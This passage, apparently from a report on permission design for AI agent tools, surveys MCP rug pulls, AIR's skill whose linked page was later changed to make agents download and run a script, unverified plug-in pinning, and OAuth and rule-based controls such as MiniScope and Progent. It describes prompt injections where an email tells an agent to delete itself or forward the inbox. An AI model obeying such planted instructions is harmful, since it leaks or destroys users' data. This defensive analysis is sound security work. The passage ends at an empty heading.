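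In July 2025, Cursor began requiring new approval after any edit to a server's entry in a project's configuration file. The security company Check Point had found that once a user approved a server, someone else with access to the file could alter the entry without triggering a new prompt. But the entry only specifies how to start or reach the server, so this check doesn't detect when a remote server changes its descriptions.

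Invariant Labs recommended pinning the tool descriptions. The client would store a hash of them at approval and recalculate it at each connection, and changing even a comma would produce a different hash. For this to work, the hash has to cover the server's whole list of tools, including their names, input fields and labels. If the client checked only the approved tools, a server could add another with a harmful description, which the model would read along with the rest.

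A changed hash doesn't show whether the developer corrected a spelling or added a hidden instruction, so a person still has to read the new text, or software has to assess it. The hash will also still match if the developer changes only the program behind the description, which is the same kind of change as the trip planner's. PolicyLayer, another vendor of agent security products, treats this as a separate form of rug pull, in which a server works as expected for a time and then begins to copy the data it receives or return harmful text.

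### Agent skills with changing links

A platform can copy an agent skill's whole folder, which ought to make skills easier to control. In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated one way this can fail. It wrote a skill that offered to build a landing page with Stitch, a Google design tool, and submitted it to a public collection of 156 agent skills. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers.

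According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR tested the agent skill against scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by the directory skills.sh, and every scanner marked it safe. The skill's folder contained nothing harmful. Its instructions were for the agent to set up Stitch by following the documentation at a web address that AIR owned, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. Once people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to instruct the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems.

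AIR says that the agent skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News notes that nobody has confirmed this figure and that AIR was launching its own marketplace of managed agent skills at the time. The basic weakness is easier to verify. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reports that the file was still publicly available in September, three months after AIR revealed the experiment, and that no line in it was malicious. Only the address was wrong, and the instructions to consult the latest documentation, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details would all be reasonable in an honest agent skill.

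Pinning the folder would not have helped, because AIR never edited it, and scanning it again would have helped only if the scanner also followed the link. Cisco's *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* argues for scanning agent skills continuously after installation, because a skill that is clean today may contain malicious code tomorrow. This is good advice for a folder that changes, but Cisco's scanner was among those that passed AIR's agent skill while the linked page was clean.

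A link can also become dangerous without its author intending it. People who write documentation often make up a web address for an example, but somebody else may own that address. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found such addresses redirecting visitors to scams, and that 349 agent skills mentioned them. An agent may never open an address that appears only in an example, so 349 is the number of exposed skills, not of victims.

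One remedy is to copy the linked instructions into the folder, so that the reviewer reads them and the pin covers them. The copy will eventually go out of date, and the author will then have to submit a new version. That drawback seems acceptable for setup instructions that an agent will carry out with the user's own access.

Attackers have also changed the folders themselves. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported research by Zenity, which sells security products for agents. Attackers had cloned agent skills and later added code that stole credentials. One family of clones had 1.7 million downloads, but downloads are a weak measure of harm. One user or automated system can download a clone many times, and some people may have downloaded one before the malicious code was added. Pinning would have protected those early downloaders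 by keeping their agents on the clean version.

An agent skill can also come under someone else's control. According to AIR's own figures, 925 agent skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of the repositories that held their code, affecting 134,000 agents. Whoever takes over a repository also gains its users' trust, including any approvals that name the repository but not a particular version.

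### Pinned versions that agents did not verify

Pinning an approval to one version of a tool works only if something checks that the installed version is the approved one. Coding agents commonly install plug-ins from repositories, where each saved version has a 40-character identifier calculated from its contents. A marketplace can review one version, record its identifier and tell the agent to install exactly that version.

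In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four coding agents requested the pinned version of a plug-in but did not check that the files they received matched it. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Someone who controlled a plug-in's repository could make the request return different code. The agent would install that code without the user clicking anything, then report that it had installed the pinned version.

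The fix is a small check in the agent. After fetching the files, the agent works out which version it has and stops if that version does not match the pin. A marketplace cannot fully solve the problem because the agent does the fetching. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports the vendors' responses as of 21 September. Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

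AIR sells a plug-in marketplace and a filter, and it says in its disclosure that customers who used them were safe. The two fixes are better evidence that the flaw was real than AIR's own account. AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the "first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem" is harder to accept. OSV's *OpenClaw B-M3*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, records a similar weakness in OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer. OpenClaw could install plug-ins from the ClawHub directory without enforcing any check that the files were intact. Its developers fixed this in version 2026.4.8.

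Red Hat (2026) warned in August that updates to Claude Code plug-ins came with no pinned version or hash, so a user who reinstalled a plug-in got whatever was in the repository's main branch at that moment. AIR describes marketplaces that do pin their plug-ins, so the protection apparently depends on where the user gets the plug-in.

Red Hat also describes how trust can extend beyond the first file, since an agent skill may invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. Pinning the folder keeps the skill, command and script unchanged if all three are inside it, but it does not pin the server or any other software that the script downloads without its own pin.

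### What each remedy would notice

The table compares six remedies. Fresh review means repeating the original review before a new version reaches users. Runtime checks examine requests and replies while the tool is in use. Renewed consent means asking the user for permission again.

| What changes | Pinned code | Pinned description | Fresh review | Repeated testing | Runtime checks | Renewed consent |
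|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that the platform can copy | Yes, if the agent verifies it | No | Yes, if each update triggers a review | Sometimes, if the replies change | Sometimes, if the change affects requests or replies | Only if another check detects the change |
| Tool description or input fields | Only if they are part of the pinned files | Yes | Yes, if each change triggers a review | Yes, if the tester compares the text | Sometimes, if the check also reads descriptions | Only if the client detects the change |
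| Behaviour of a remote server | No | No | No, because nothing triggers it | Sometimes | Sometimes, if the change affects requests or replies | No |
| Linked content | No | No | Only if the reviewer opens the link after the change | Only if the tester follows links | Sometimes, when the agent fetches the page or acts on it | No |
| Ownership | No, but it keeps out the new owner's code | No, but it keeps out new descriptions | Yes, if it includes an identity check | No | No | Only if the platform reports the sale or takeover |

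Renewed consent depends on the other remedies, because the client must detect a change before it can prompt the user. Even then, the user may struggle to judge the change. A rewritten paragraph of instructions for a model is harder to understand than a new input field for a passport number. Clients could prompt users about new kinds of data or actions and leave wording changes to the platform's reviewers.

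For a remote server, the table lists only repeated testing and runtime checks, and both can fail. A runtime check that Le and colleagues built for Alexa gives some idea of what is possible. Whenever a skill's reply asks for personal information, the program looks for a matching permission, then for matching words in the skill's description. If it finds neither, a language model judges whether the description implies a need for the information. For example, the program lets a skill that finds nearby restaurants ask for a postcode, but produces a warning when a skill that gives pest control tips asks for a phone number.

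The program stores each verdict under a hash of the skill's identifier, permissions, description and reply. If the developer changes the reply, the hash no longer matches and the program makes a new judgement. This is close to pinning a server's behaviour, one reply at a time. In the researchers' collection from the American store, 141 of the program's 142 warnings were correct. The incorrect one was for a story in which one character asked another for an address. The delay averaged 0.09 seconds over a test set of 1,000 skills, though a reply that needed the language model took 1.38 seconds.

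Those results come from skills whose developers were not trying to defeat the program. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who knew how it worked could write a description to justify the request. An agent may also send a date of birth in an input field without the tool asking anyone a question, so a check for agents would have to examine what the agent sends as well as what the tool returns. That check still could not detect a booking service that receives a phone number for a good reason and then sells it. A sandbox can limit what a changed tool reaches on the user's computer, but not what happens to data the agent has already sent to the server.

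### The cost to honest developers

Requiring a new review after every change would be hard to apply to the many tools that exist to provide changing information, such as weather forecasts, headlines and timetables. *Alexa, Is Dynamic Content Safe?* (McClaran, Walker and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,407 of the more popular Alexa skills and estimated that 34% had dynamic content, meaning material that can alter a skill's responses without new code or a new submission. The researchers judged this from what the skills said and did not compare replies over time.

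The same study found that 95% of the skills used some external resource, and that updates to these resources did not trigger recertification. Many of the resources are only images or sound files. The team classed 7% of skill conversations as problematic because of dynamic content, so a rule that treated every change as suspicious would mostly burden developers who had done nothing wrong. The rule would also be unworkable for a booking tool, whose list of free tables may change every minute.

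Reviewing every change to a program is more realistic, but the errors add up. If a developer releases a harmless update each week and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of them, the developer has a 93% chance of at least one wrongful rejection in a year and can expect between two and three on average. This problem affected the Alexa developer who told Seymour and colleagues that Amazon had rejected an update over a two-year-old feature. Le and colleagues accept that stricter vetting could slow developers down, and suggest that clear policies and useful feedback would reduce the burden.

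Delay can also make users less safe, because a pin that blocks malicious updates also blocks security fixes until someone reviews them and moves the pin. A platform can review urgent fixes first, but this gives attackers a reason to describe their updates as urgent. Comparing the new version with the old one helps, since a genuine fix is often small and a reviewer can read the changed lines quickly.

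Asking users to approve every change to a tool adds to their work. Someone with 20 tools, each of which changes its description once a month, would get 240 extra approval requests a year. Most would concern trivial edits, so the user would learn to approve requests without reading them.

Platforms can reduce these problems by separating the parts of a tool that need to change often from those that do not. The restaurant's list of free tables is data, and the developer should be able to update it without approval. The tool's description, input fields and server address seldom need to change, so the platform can pin them and review each edit. A new field for a date of birth would then have to wait for approval. The developer could still change the program on the server without notice, so the platform would have to keep testing the tool while it remained in the directory.

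## Deciding what each permission covers

A user who lets an agent "use email" may be thinking of one message to a friend, but the agent may now be able to read, send and delete everything in the account. How much access it gets depends on the unit in which the platform grants permission. Suppose the agent has booked the table for Friday and the user types, "Email Alice the details." The platform could use any of these units:

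| Unit | Example of a grant | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tool | Use the email tool | Read, send or delete any message |
| Function | Send email | Send anything to anyone |
| Argument | Send email to Alice | Send Alice the wrong details, or a hundred messages |
| Resource | Read the restaurant's confirmation | Pass its contents to another tool |
| Purpose | Do what is needed to tell Alice about the booking | Anything that the software wrongly judges to fit |
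| Period | Use the email tool for ten minutes | Read, send or delete any message in that time |

Designers can combine units, for instance by allowing messages to Alice for ten minutes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds limits on the access that one agent passes to another and on the data that a tool returns to the model. A calendar tool could then report when the user is free without revealing any appointments.

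### Broad units on phones and Alexa

Android sorts related permissions into groups and prompts the user once for each group. If the user lets an app read the address book and the app later requests permission to edit it, Android normally grants this without asking the user again, because both permissions are in the contacts group. This saves a prompt, but editing carries risks that reading doesn't. Groups can also be too broad. Android once grouped permission to read the call history with permission to make calls, and Google separated the two in Android 9.

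Most Alexa permissions cover a kind of personal data. *SkillVet* counted 11 types of permission in 2020, including some for lists, reminders and payments. An Alexa skill could request the device's full address or only its country and postcode, which is enough for a weather forecast. Users can understand a list this short, but it omits some kinds of data. For example, it has no permission for date of birth, so a developer who wants a user's date of birth has no permission to declare.

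Few developers used the list. Edu and colleagues collected 112,029 different skills from 11 national stores, and only 2,608 of them (2.3%) requested any permission.

### Asking aloud for protected data

Skills other than those 2,608 also collected personal data, by asking for it aloud. Instead of requesting permission for the phone number on the customer's account, Table Finder could ask, "What number can the restaurant reach you on?"

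Amazon's documentation required skills to declare a permission even for spoken requests. Le and colleagues found that Amazon's reviewers instead judged requests by whether they were relevant to the skill, so all five of the altered skills with relevant requests stayed in the store.

Relevance is a weak substitute for permission because the reviewer decides in place of the user, and a developer can satisfy the reviewer by inventing a use for the data. One test skill that asked for the user's full name and then greeted the user by name passed review.

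Of the 141 suspicious skills in Le and colleagues' collection, the most worrying are the 34 that asked for something other than a name: ten asked for an email address, nine for a phone number, eight for a birthday and seven for a location, including four that asked for a home address. The 637 skills that asked aloud for personal data were only about 1% of the collection, so most developers were not collecting data this way, though any of them could have.

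Amazon's input types did little to restrict what was recorded, since the type for street names would also record an email address. A guessing game with a legitimate reason to accept spoken numbers could start collecting phone numbers.

Developers could also get around the permissions through account linking. A user who links an account leaves Alexa for a login page, often on the developer's own site, where the developer can ask for any information. Edu and colleagues found 5,230 skills with account linking, twice the number that used permissions. They went through the linking process by hand for 70 of these skills, and 65 requested personal data. One of them helped British pupils revise for school exams. It already had permission to access the user's full name and email address, and its linking page also asked for a postal address.

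### What privacy policies left out

Amazon also required skills that collected personal data to explain this in a privacy policy. Lentzsch and colleagues found that 23.3% of the skills using Amazon's permissions did not fully disclose the types of data involved. Edu and colleagues found a higher figure, 43%, among 1,758 such skills in five English-speaking markets. In 442 cases the policy was missing or unreachable or did not mention the data, and in another 306 it was vague or incomplete. The team counted dead links as failures, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

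Disclosure was worse among skills that asked for personal data aloud. Edu and colleagues examined 100 skills that other researchers had found collecting personal data in conversation. Of these, 35 disclosed nothing relevant and 20 disclosed only part of it. One skill asked for the user's name to pay them compliments, and its privacy policy link led to a pornographic site.

A complete privacy policy would not have protected many users, because people are unlikely to look one up halfway through a conversation with a speaker. Reviewers can make more use of it by comparing it with the skill's permissions and with what the skill asks users. Edu and colleagues built software that compares policies with permissions, and its results matched human judgement on 93% of 972 policies it had not processed before.

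### The text field as a way round permissions

An agent tool can collect personal data through any free-text field. Suppose a restaurant-booking tool has a field called "notes for the restaurant", and its description suggests including anything that would help staff look after the guest. An agent might add the user's birthday, phone number and allergies. The user's permission to make bookings does not limit what the agent puts in the notes.

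This is worse than the voice version in one respect, because the user is never asked and so has no chance to refuse. The older pattern also exists. In a 2023 study of ChatGPT plug-ins, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner described some for managing remote computers that asked for login credentials in the chat.

Developers can restrict some fields to a date, a number or a choice from a list, and a platform can require this where it makes sense. Some free text will remain, because restaurants, for example, need to know about allergies. Limiting what the model receives is more dependable, because an agent cannot pass on a passport number it never received.

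### Access tokens and their scopes

An email service issues an agent an access token with one or more scopes attached. Most large services issue such tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets outside software use an account without learning the password. Each scope covers a set of functions, and the service accepts any call to those functions from whoever holds the token.

A scope can allow an app to send email, but it does not normally limit that permission to a single message to Alice. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that dividing scopes more finely cannot fully solve this, because a scope covers a kind of operation and the user's request concerns one particular operation. The server treats every call that the scope permits as equally legitimate, and someone who steals the token can make any of those calls.

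Even within these limits, agent makers have requested more access than they need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the scopes that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the smallest scopes their functions needed, and found that six connectors requested too much.

| Connector | Functions allowed by the requested scopes | Functions allowed by the smallest sufficient scopes |
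|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were advertised as read-only, but their tokens also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. In Claude's Google Drive connector, the scope that went beyond reading was optional. The companies may have changed these settings since. Excess scope matters only when a prompt injection or a mistake leads the agent to try something the user never wanted.

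### Finding the smallest set of scopes

MiniScope is a program that sits between the agent and the user's accounts. The agent submits its plan as a list of function calls. MiniScope works out the smallest set of scopes that covers those calls, then asks the user to grant any that the agent does not yet have.

An email service might have ten functions and three scopes. "Read" covers listing, reading and searching messages. "Send" covers only sending. "Full" covers those four functions plus drafting, labelling, archiving, deleting, editing filters and setting up automatic forwarding. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of functions it allows, so the weights are 3, 1 and 10.

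Let x be 1 for a scope that the program selects and 0 for one that it leaves out. To reply to Alice's latest message, the agent has to list, read and send. The program minimises

3x(Read) + 1x(Send) + 10x(Full)

on condition that x(Read) + x(Full) ≥ 1, which covers listing and reading, and x(Send) + x(Full) ≥ 1, which covers sending.

| Request | Functions needed | Sufficient sets and their costs | Selected |
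|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's email | List, read | Read (3); Full (10) | Read |
| Reply to Alice's latest message | List, read, send | Read and Send (4); Full (10) | Read and Send |
| Delete last week's newsletters | Search, delete | Full (10) | Full |

As the last row shows, to delete a few newsletters, the agent has to get a scope that also lets it forward all the user's mail to a stranger. MiniScope cannot fix this, because only the email service can create a narrower scope.

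When the agent makes a new plan, the program keeps the scopes the user has already granted and adds as little further access as the plan needs. A user who has allowed Read for the summary would see a prompt only for Send when the agent needs to reply. The user can allow a scope once, for the current session, or always. If the user chooses "always" for Full while clearing out newsletters, every later request runs with full access.

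Zhu and colleagues give an example of an attack that this would expose. A user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which now needs full access, so MiniScope sends the user an unexpected permission request. If the instruction had instead been to send a copy of the reply to somebody else, MiniScope would not have prompted the user, because the agent already had permission to send.

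The program added 1% to 6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the scopes, and the three proprietary ones, including GPT-5, matched the program's answer in 70% to 83% of cases. Those models are now old. Six frontier models did far better in Xu's *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), picking a grant that could not be narrowed further in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But they chose from a list of sufficient grants, which is easier than working out the scopes from documentation, so the two results measure slightly different skills.

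### When there is no smallest grant

The number of functions a permission covers is a crude measure of its power. Google Calendar has one scope for reading events and another for reading only public events. MiniScope ranks the second as broader because it covers more functions, even though it applies to fewer events.

Xu shows that the problem goes beyond any one way of counting. A grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. A task can have two minimal grants, each of which permits something that the other does not. To read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use either of these:

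| | BigQuery scope | Read-only scope for Google's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Functions allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Functions that change something | 144 | 61 |

A program that counts functions would select the first, but someone worried about damaged data would prefer the second. Xu found more than one minimal grant for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft 365, and for 3.2% on Google's services. He generated the tasks from the companies' permission tables, so these figures describe the tables rather than how often a working agent runs into the problem.

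The choice of grant can matter a great deal. One minimal grant for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel allows 6 operations, and another allows 265. Microsoft rates its permissions on a four-point scale, but often gives such pairs the same rating. In one such pair, one permission reaches 11 functions and the other reaches 355. The frontier models in Xu's test also did less well here. In 22% of decisions, they picked a grant when another on the list was at least as good on all four of his risk measures and better on at least one.

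Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That could work for a company's administrator, but someone booking a restaurant table is unlikely to compare 286 functions with 565. The service could help more by adding an intermediate scope, which would remove the dilemma for everyone.

MCP's guidance is to start with few scopes and request more as the need arises. At least on Google's services, these small requests rarely add up to more access than one well-planned request would give. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows in which the agent took the narrowest option at each step, and about 99% ended with no more access than the whole job required.

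### Rules for particular arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines permissions more finely than scopes do. It checks each tool call against a list of rules, which can restrict the arguments as well as the function. It blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

In one example of how Progent works, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model then proposes new rules that let the agent read the 20 latest emails, look up a Slack username and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the username, the model narrows the posting rule so that the agent can post only to that person. One of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward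 the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt and the agent finishes the summary.

The same instruction could also mislead the model that writes the rules, so a separate program compares each new set of rules with the old one. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow no calls that the old rules blocked, and otherwise they need approval. On AgentDojo, a set of everyday agent tasks with planted attacks, 6% of updates needed approval.

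Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained as useful as before. In that test they approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The result therefore reflects how well the model wrote the rules, and a user who refused suspicious expansions might stop even more attacks.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, which people write badly, and that a malicious tool result could lead the model to relax those rules. The check on expansions addresses the second objection if somebody reads the requests, but it doesn't address the first. A correct rule can also leave a gap. The Slack rule, for example, fixes the recipient but allows any text in the message, which is the same problem as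 with the restaurant notes.

*Beyond OAuth* proposes deriving the limits from the user's request, including limits that link one call to another. A payment, for example, might have to match the amount on an invoice that the agent fetched from a different service. In the paper's tests, this allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. However, *Authorization Architectures* points out that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could produce broader limits than the user intended.

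### Permissions for resources

A rule about the email tool does not help if the agent can reach the same mailbox through a browser, as ChatGPT's agent mode did in Michael and Roesner's test. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) instead attaches permissions to the resource, so the permissions apply however the agent reaches it.

An application arranges its data in a hierarchy, such as a calendar's years, months and days. Each permission pairs an action with a place in that hierarchy, so permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month. When the agent makes a call, the application works out which resources it needs, and AC4A allows the call only if the user's permissions together cover all of them.

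In a demonstration of AC4A, an agent with permission to read June's calendar entries could not read July's or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the credit card details. In the browser, AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page with dark boxes before the agent saw it. These staged examples show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how well it would resist determined attackers.

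Sharma and Grossman consider upkeep AC4A's main practical weakness. Somebody has to specify which resource each function and each part of a web page belongs to, and revise this whenever the application changes. Parts of a page that nobody has labelled stay visible, whereas Progent blocks whatever its rules leave out. AC4A cannot easily express a limit such as "spend no more than $200", but Progent can. Its permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent that was allowed to move one appointment could, a week later, delete another scheduled for the same day.

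AC4A relies on the application to report accurately what each call accesses. That is reasonable for a calendar the user already trusts, but an unknown developer could build a booking tool that reports a request for personal data as a search for available restaurant tables.

### How fine to make the units

Fine-grained permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, but someone has to choose them. Slack has 84 permission scopes for 247 functions, while Google's cloud storage service has five for 81. Zhu and colleagues had MiniScope ask for permission by scope because they expected people to approve finer requests without reading them. In their simulation of three months of Gmail use, a model playing a cautious user answered about a quarter as many requests with scopes as with a separate permission for each function.

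Narrow limits also block legitimate work. An agent allowed to read only the 20 latest emails will fail if the one it needs is the 21st. *Authorization Architectures* recommends judging permission systems by the legitimate requests they refuse and the work they create for users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

Many designers try to set detailed limits without making users write the rules themselves. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, six let users describe permissions in ordinary language and five predict permissions from the request or its context. Both approaches reduce the user's work, but a model may misunderstand the user, who may never see the resulting rule.

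Some functions need more detailed permissions than others. A single broad permission is enough for looking up available restaurant tables, because a mistake there would do little harm. Permissions to send messages, make payments or delete things justify limits on the recipient, the amount or the particular item. The user's request often includes these details. For example, "Email Alice the details" names the recipient, and permission to email her could expire once the message is sent. An agent could still combine permitted actions in harmful ways, but it would have fewer of them to combine.

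## Deciding when to ask the user

An agent that may email only Alice, and only once, will need a new permission for almost everything else it does. The narrower the permissions, the more it matters when the platform asks for them. There are four main options, shown here with the restaurant-booking tool:

| Timing | What happens with the booking tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At installation | The user accepts everything the tool may ever do when connecting it | The user has no particular task in mind yet |
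| On first use | The user approves the first booking, and the agent reuses the answer | A later booking may differ in ways the user cares about |
| On every use | The user approves each search and each booking | The user gets tired and stops reading |
| Only for exceptions | Searches and free bookings go ahead, but the user has to approve a non-refundable deposit | Someone has to define the exceptions beforehand |

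Phone makers have used prompts at installation and on first use for years, and researchers have measured how people respond to both.

### Asking at installation

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied install-time prompts in autumn 2011, when Android used no other kind of permission prompt. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during a given installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know permissions existed.

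Each survey respondent also saw three permission warnings and had to pick out what each one allowed an app to do. Only 3% got all three right. The test was hard, since it expected people to know, for example, that permission to read the calendar does not include permission to edit it. Results were more encouraging in the laboratory interviews, where about a quarter of participants showed a competent, if imperfect, understanding, and a fifth could describe a time when the permissions had made them cancel an installation.

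Install-time prompts therefore helped a minority of users. For everyone else they came at a bad moment, when the user had already chosen the app and just wanted to finish installing it, but had not yet seen the features that needed the permissions. Connecting an agent to an email account is similar, because the login page lists the scopes before the user has asked the agent to do anything with them.

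### Asking every time or only the first time

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured how often a phone would interrupt people if it asked about every access. They gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android to use as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, more than 100,000 per person per day.

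Many of these requests were harmless, such as checks for a network connection. But requests that gave an app access to the user's location, text messages or browser history occurred 5,111 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds, which is too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time.

For 75.1% of all requests, users also had no sign that the requesting app was running, usually because the screen was off. In one case, the music app Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location, while the participant was playing Solitaire.

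Asking only the first time an app requests a given permission greatly reduces the number of prompts. Wijesekera and colleagues calculated that each participant would have seen 16 prompts during the week under this approach. But the first answer poorly predicted what the user wanted later. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots taken when apps had requested sensitive data and asked whether they would have blocked the request. When the same app and permission came up twice, the participant's answers agreed in only 51.3% of cases.

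That rate of agreement is roughly what chance would produce. Participants wanted to block 35% of the requests they saw in screenshots, and two unrelated answers with that refusal rate would agree 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the repeated cases may have had a different refusal rate.

Agreement rose to 83.5% when the researchers treated requests from a visible app and requests from the same app in the background as separate questions. This would have raised the number of prompts from 16 to 29 per person, which seems a small increase for a much better guide to later answers. The exact percentages are less reliable than the difference between them, because they come from a few dozen people answering hypothetical questions.

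*User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, based on a review of 150 popular apps, draws a similar distinction. If the user presses a button to import contacts, the press is good evidence that they consent to the app reading their address book. There is no such evidence for background access, so it needs separate authorisation.

### Requests that fit the situation

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why visibility matters so much. Under this theory, passing on information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting where someone shared it. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to an employer, even though the results are the same.

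Wijesekera and colleagues applied the theory to phones by treating any access that went against the user's expectations as a violation. Expectations are easier to measure than norms, but people can come to expect intrusive behaviour without accepting it.

The results fit the theory fairly well. Wijesekera and colleagues found that participants wanted to block 29% of requests from visible apps and 43% of those from invisible ones. They thought just over half of the requests they wanted to block were irrelevant to what the app did. When the screen was on, the app's identity and visibility helped predict a participant's answer, but adding the type of data did not improve the prediction. A rule such as "always allow location" therefore leaves out much of what people care about.

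Android 6.0 later let researchers study real decisions about runtime prompts. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. They used their own phones and answered short questions right after some decisions. They accepted 84% of permission requests, though about half of the participants refused at least one. The most common reason for refusing, given in 41% of cases, was that the app shouldn't need the permission. Participants also often said they expected the app to work without it or could always allow it later.

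A high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean people were happy with what they allowed. Right after allowing a request, participants said they were comfortable with it in 90% of cases. But in the final survey, they were not at all comfortable with 29% of the examples of access that the researchers described. These figures suggest that people can press "allow" without understanding or accepting everything that follows. They don't show that people changed their minds, because the final survey included apps from before the study and didn't mention that the apps already had the access.

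One result does not fit a simple account of context. Participants refused 43% of location requests from travel and local apps but 11% of those from communication apps, although a travel app usually has a more obvious need for location. The numbers were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but a designer who guessed people's expectations from an app's category could easily get them wrong.

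*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence on expectations. The researchers used an Android app, PrivaDroid, to follow 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days each, and recorded about 36,000 permission decisions. Participants were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected, even after the researchers allowed for country, privacy attitudes and other factors. Some people may have called a request unexpected because they had just refused it, but the expectations that participants reported when they installed an app, before using it, also predicted their decisions.

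People can also refuse few requests without being careless. About 29% of the participants who described themselves as privacy-sensitive refused few requests. Cao and colleagues found that these people tended to predict more accurately which permissions an app would request, so they may have accepted more requests because they understood them better.

### How Android and iOS changed

Phone makers have since narrowed what a user's first answer covers. In 2019, iOS 13 let users allow location access just once, and Android 10 let them limit it to times when the app was in use, an option that iPhones already had. Android 11 added one-time permission for location, the camera and the microphone in 2020. It also removed background location from the ordinary prompt, so users have to allow it in the phone's settings. If nobody opens an app for several months, Android now withdraws the app's sensitive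 permissions, and the app has to request them again.

Google reported in 2020 that more than half of the Android users who were offered the option to share their location only while using an app chose it. Evidently many people had wanted an option between yes and no. This does not show whether apps' later access matched users' wishes any better. To find out, researchers would have to use newer phones to repeat the 2015 comparison of users' first and later answers.

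Expiry should suit agents particularly well because it removes permissions the user has probably forgotten and doesn't interrupt the user until the agent needs the access again.

### Asking without a screen

A phone can leave a prompt on the screen until the user has read it, but a voice assistant has to speak the prompt, and a 20-word question takes about eight seconds to say.

Alexa mostly avoids this by sending permission requests to its phone app, where the user can read them on a card. But the user has to interrupt the conversation to do so, which may help explain why so few skills used Amazon's permissions.

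Google's assistant asked for permission aloud. The developer supplied a reason, such as finding nearby restaurants, and the assistant named the data it would share and asked whether that was OK. Amazon later introduced spoken permission for a few functions, including reminders. The skill hands the conversation over to Alexa, which asks for permission, listens for yes or no, and passes the answer back to the skill.

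Because Amazon words the question, the developer can't phrase it misleadingly. But skills normally speak in Alexa's own voice, so a user can't easily tell whether a question comes from Amazon or from the developer. Anyone in the room can also answer, including a child. Spoken permission is reasonable for a reminder, which the user can cancel, but much less reasonable for sharing a home address.

Frequent spoken prompts would also be tiresome. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on voice assistants in which people wanted control over their data but disliked excessive prompts.

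### Why agents make both timings harder

Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight. It might take the dates from the user's request and the name and date of birth from its memory, then ask the user for a credit card number. Asking permission to use each item would interrupt the user several times, and nobody would know at installation which details a future flight would require. Wu and colleagues still consider installation a suitable time to connect an account, but they want software to make many of the later decisions.

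The number of requests alone doesn't prove their case, because phones also had too many to ask about each one, and asking on first use reduced them to a few prompts a week. Asking on first use works less well for agents because what they do with a permission varies much more. An app's code stays the same between updates, whereas an agent's next action may depend on an email it has just read. If a user lets an agent email Alice, that is little evidence that they would let it email a stranger. The platform could ask again for each new recipient, but a busy agent would then produce many more prompts.

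More prompts wouldn't necessarily produce good decisions. In Wu and colleagues' study of 205 people, participants often allowed access to data that the task did not need or refused access to data that it did.

### Five commercial agents in 2026

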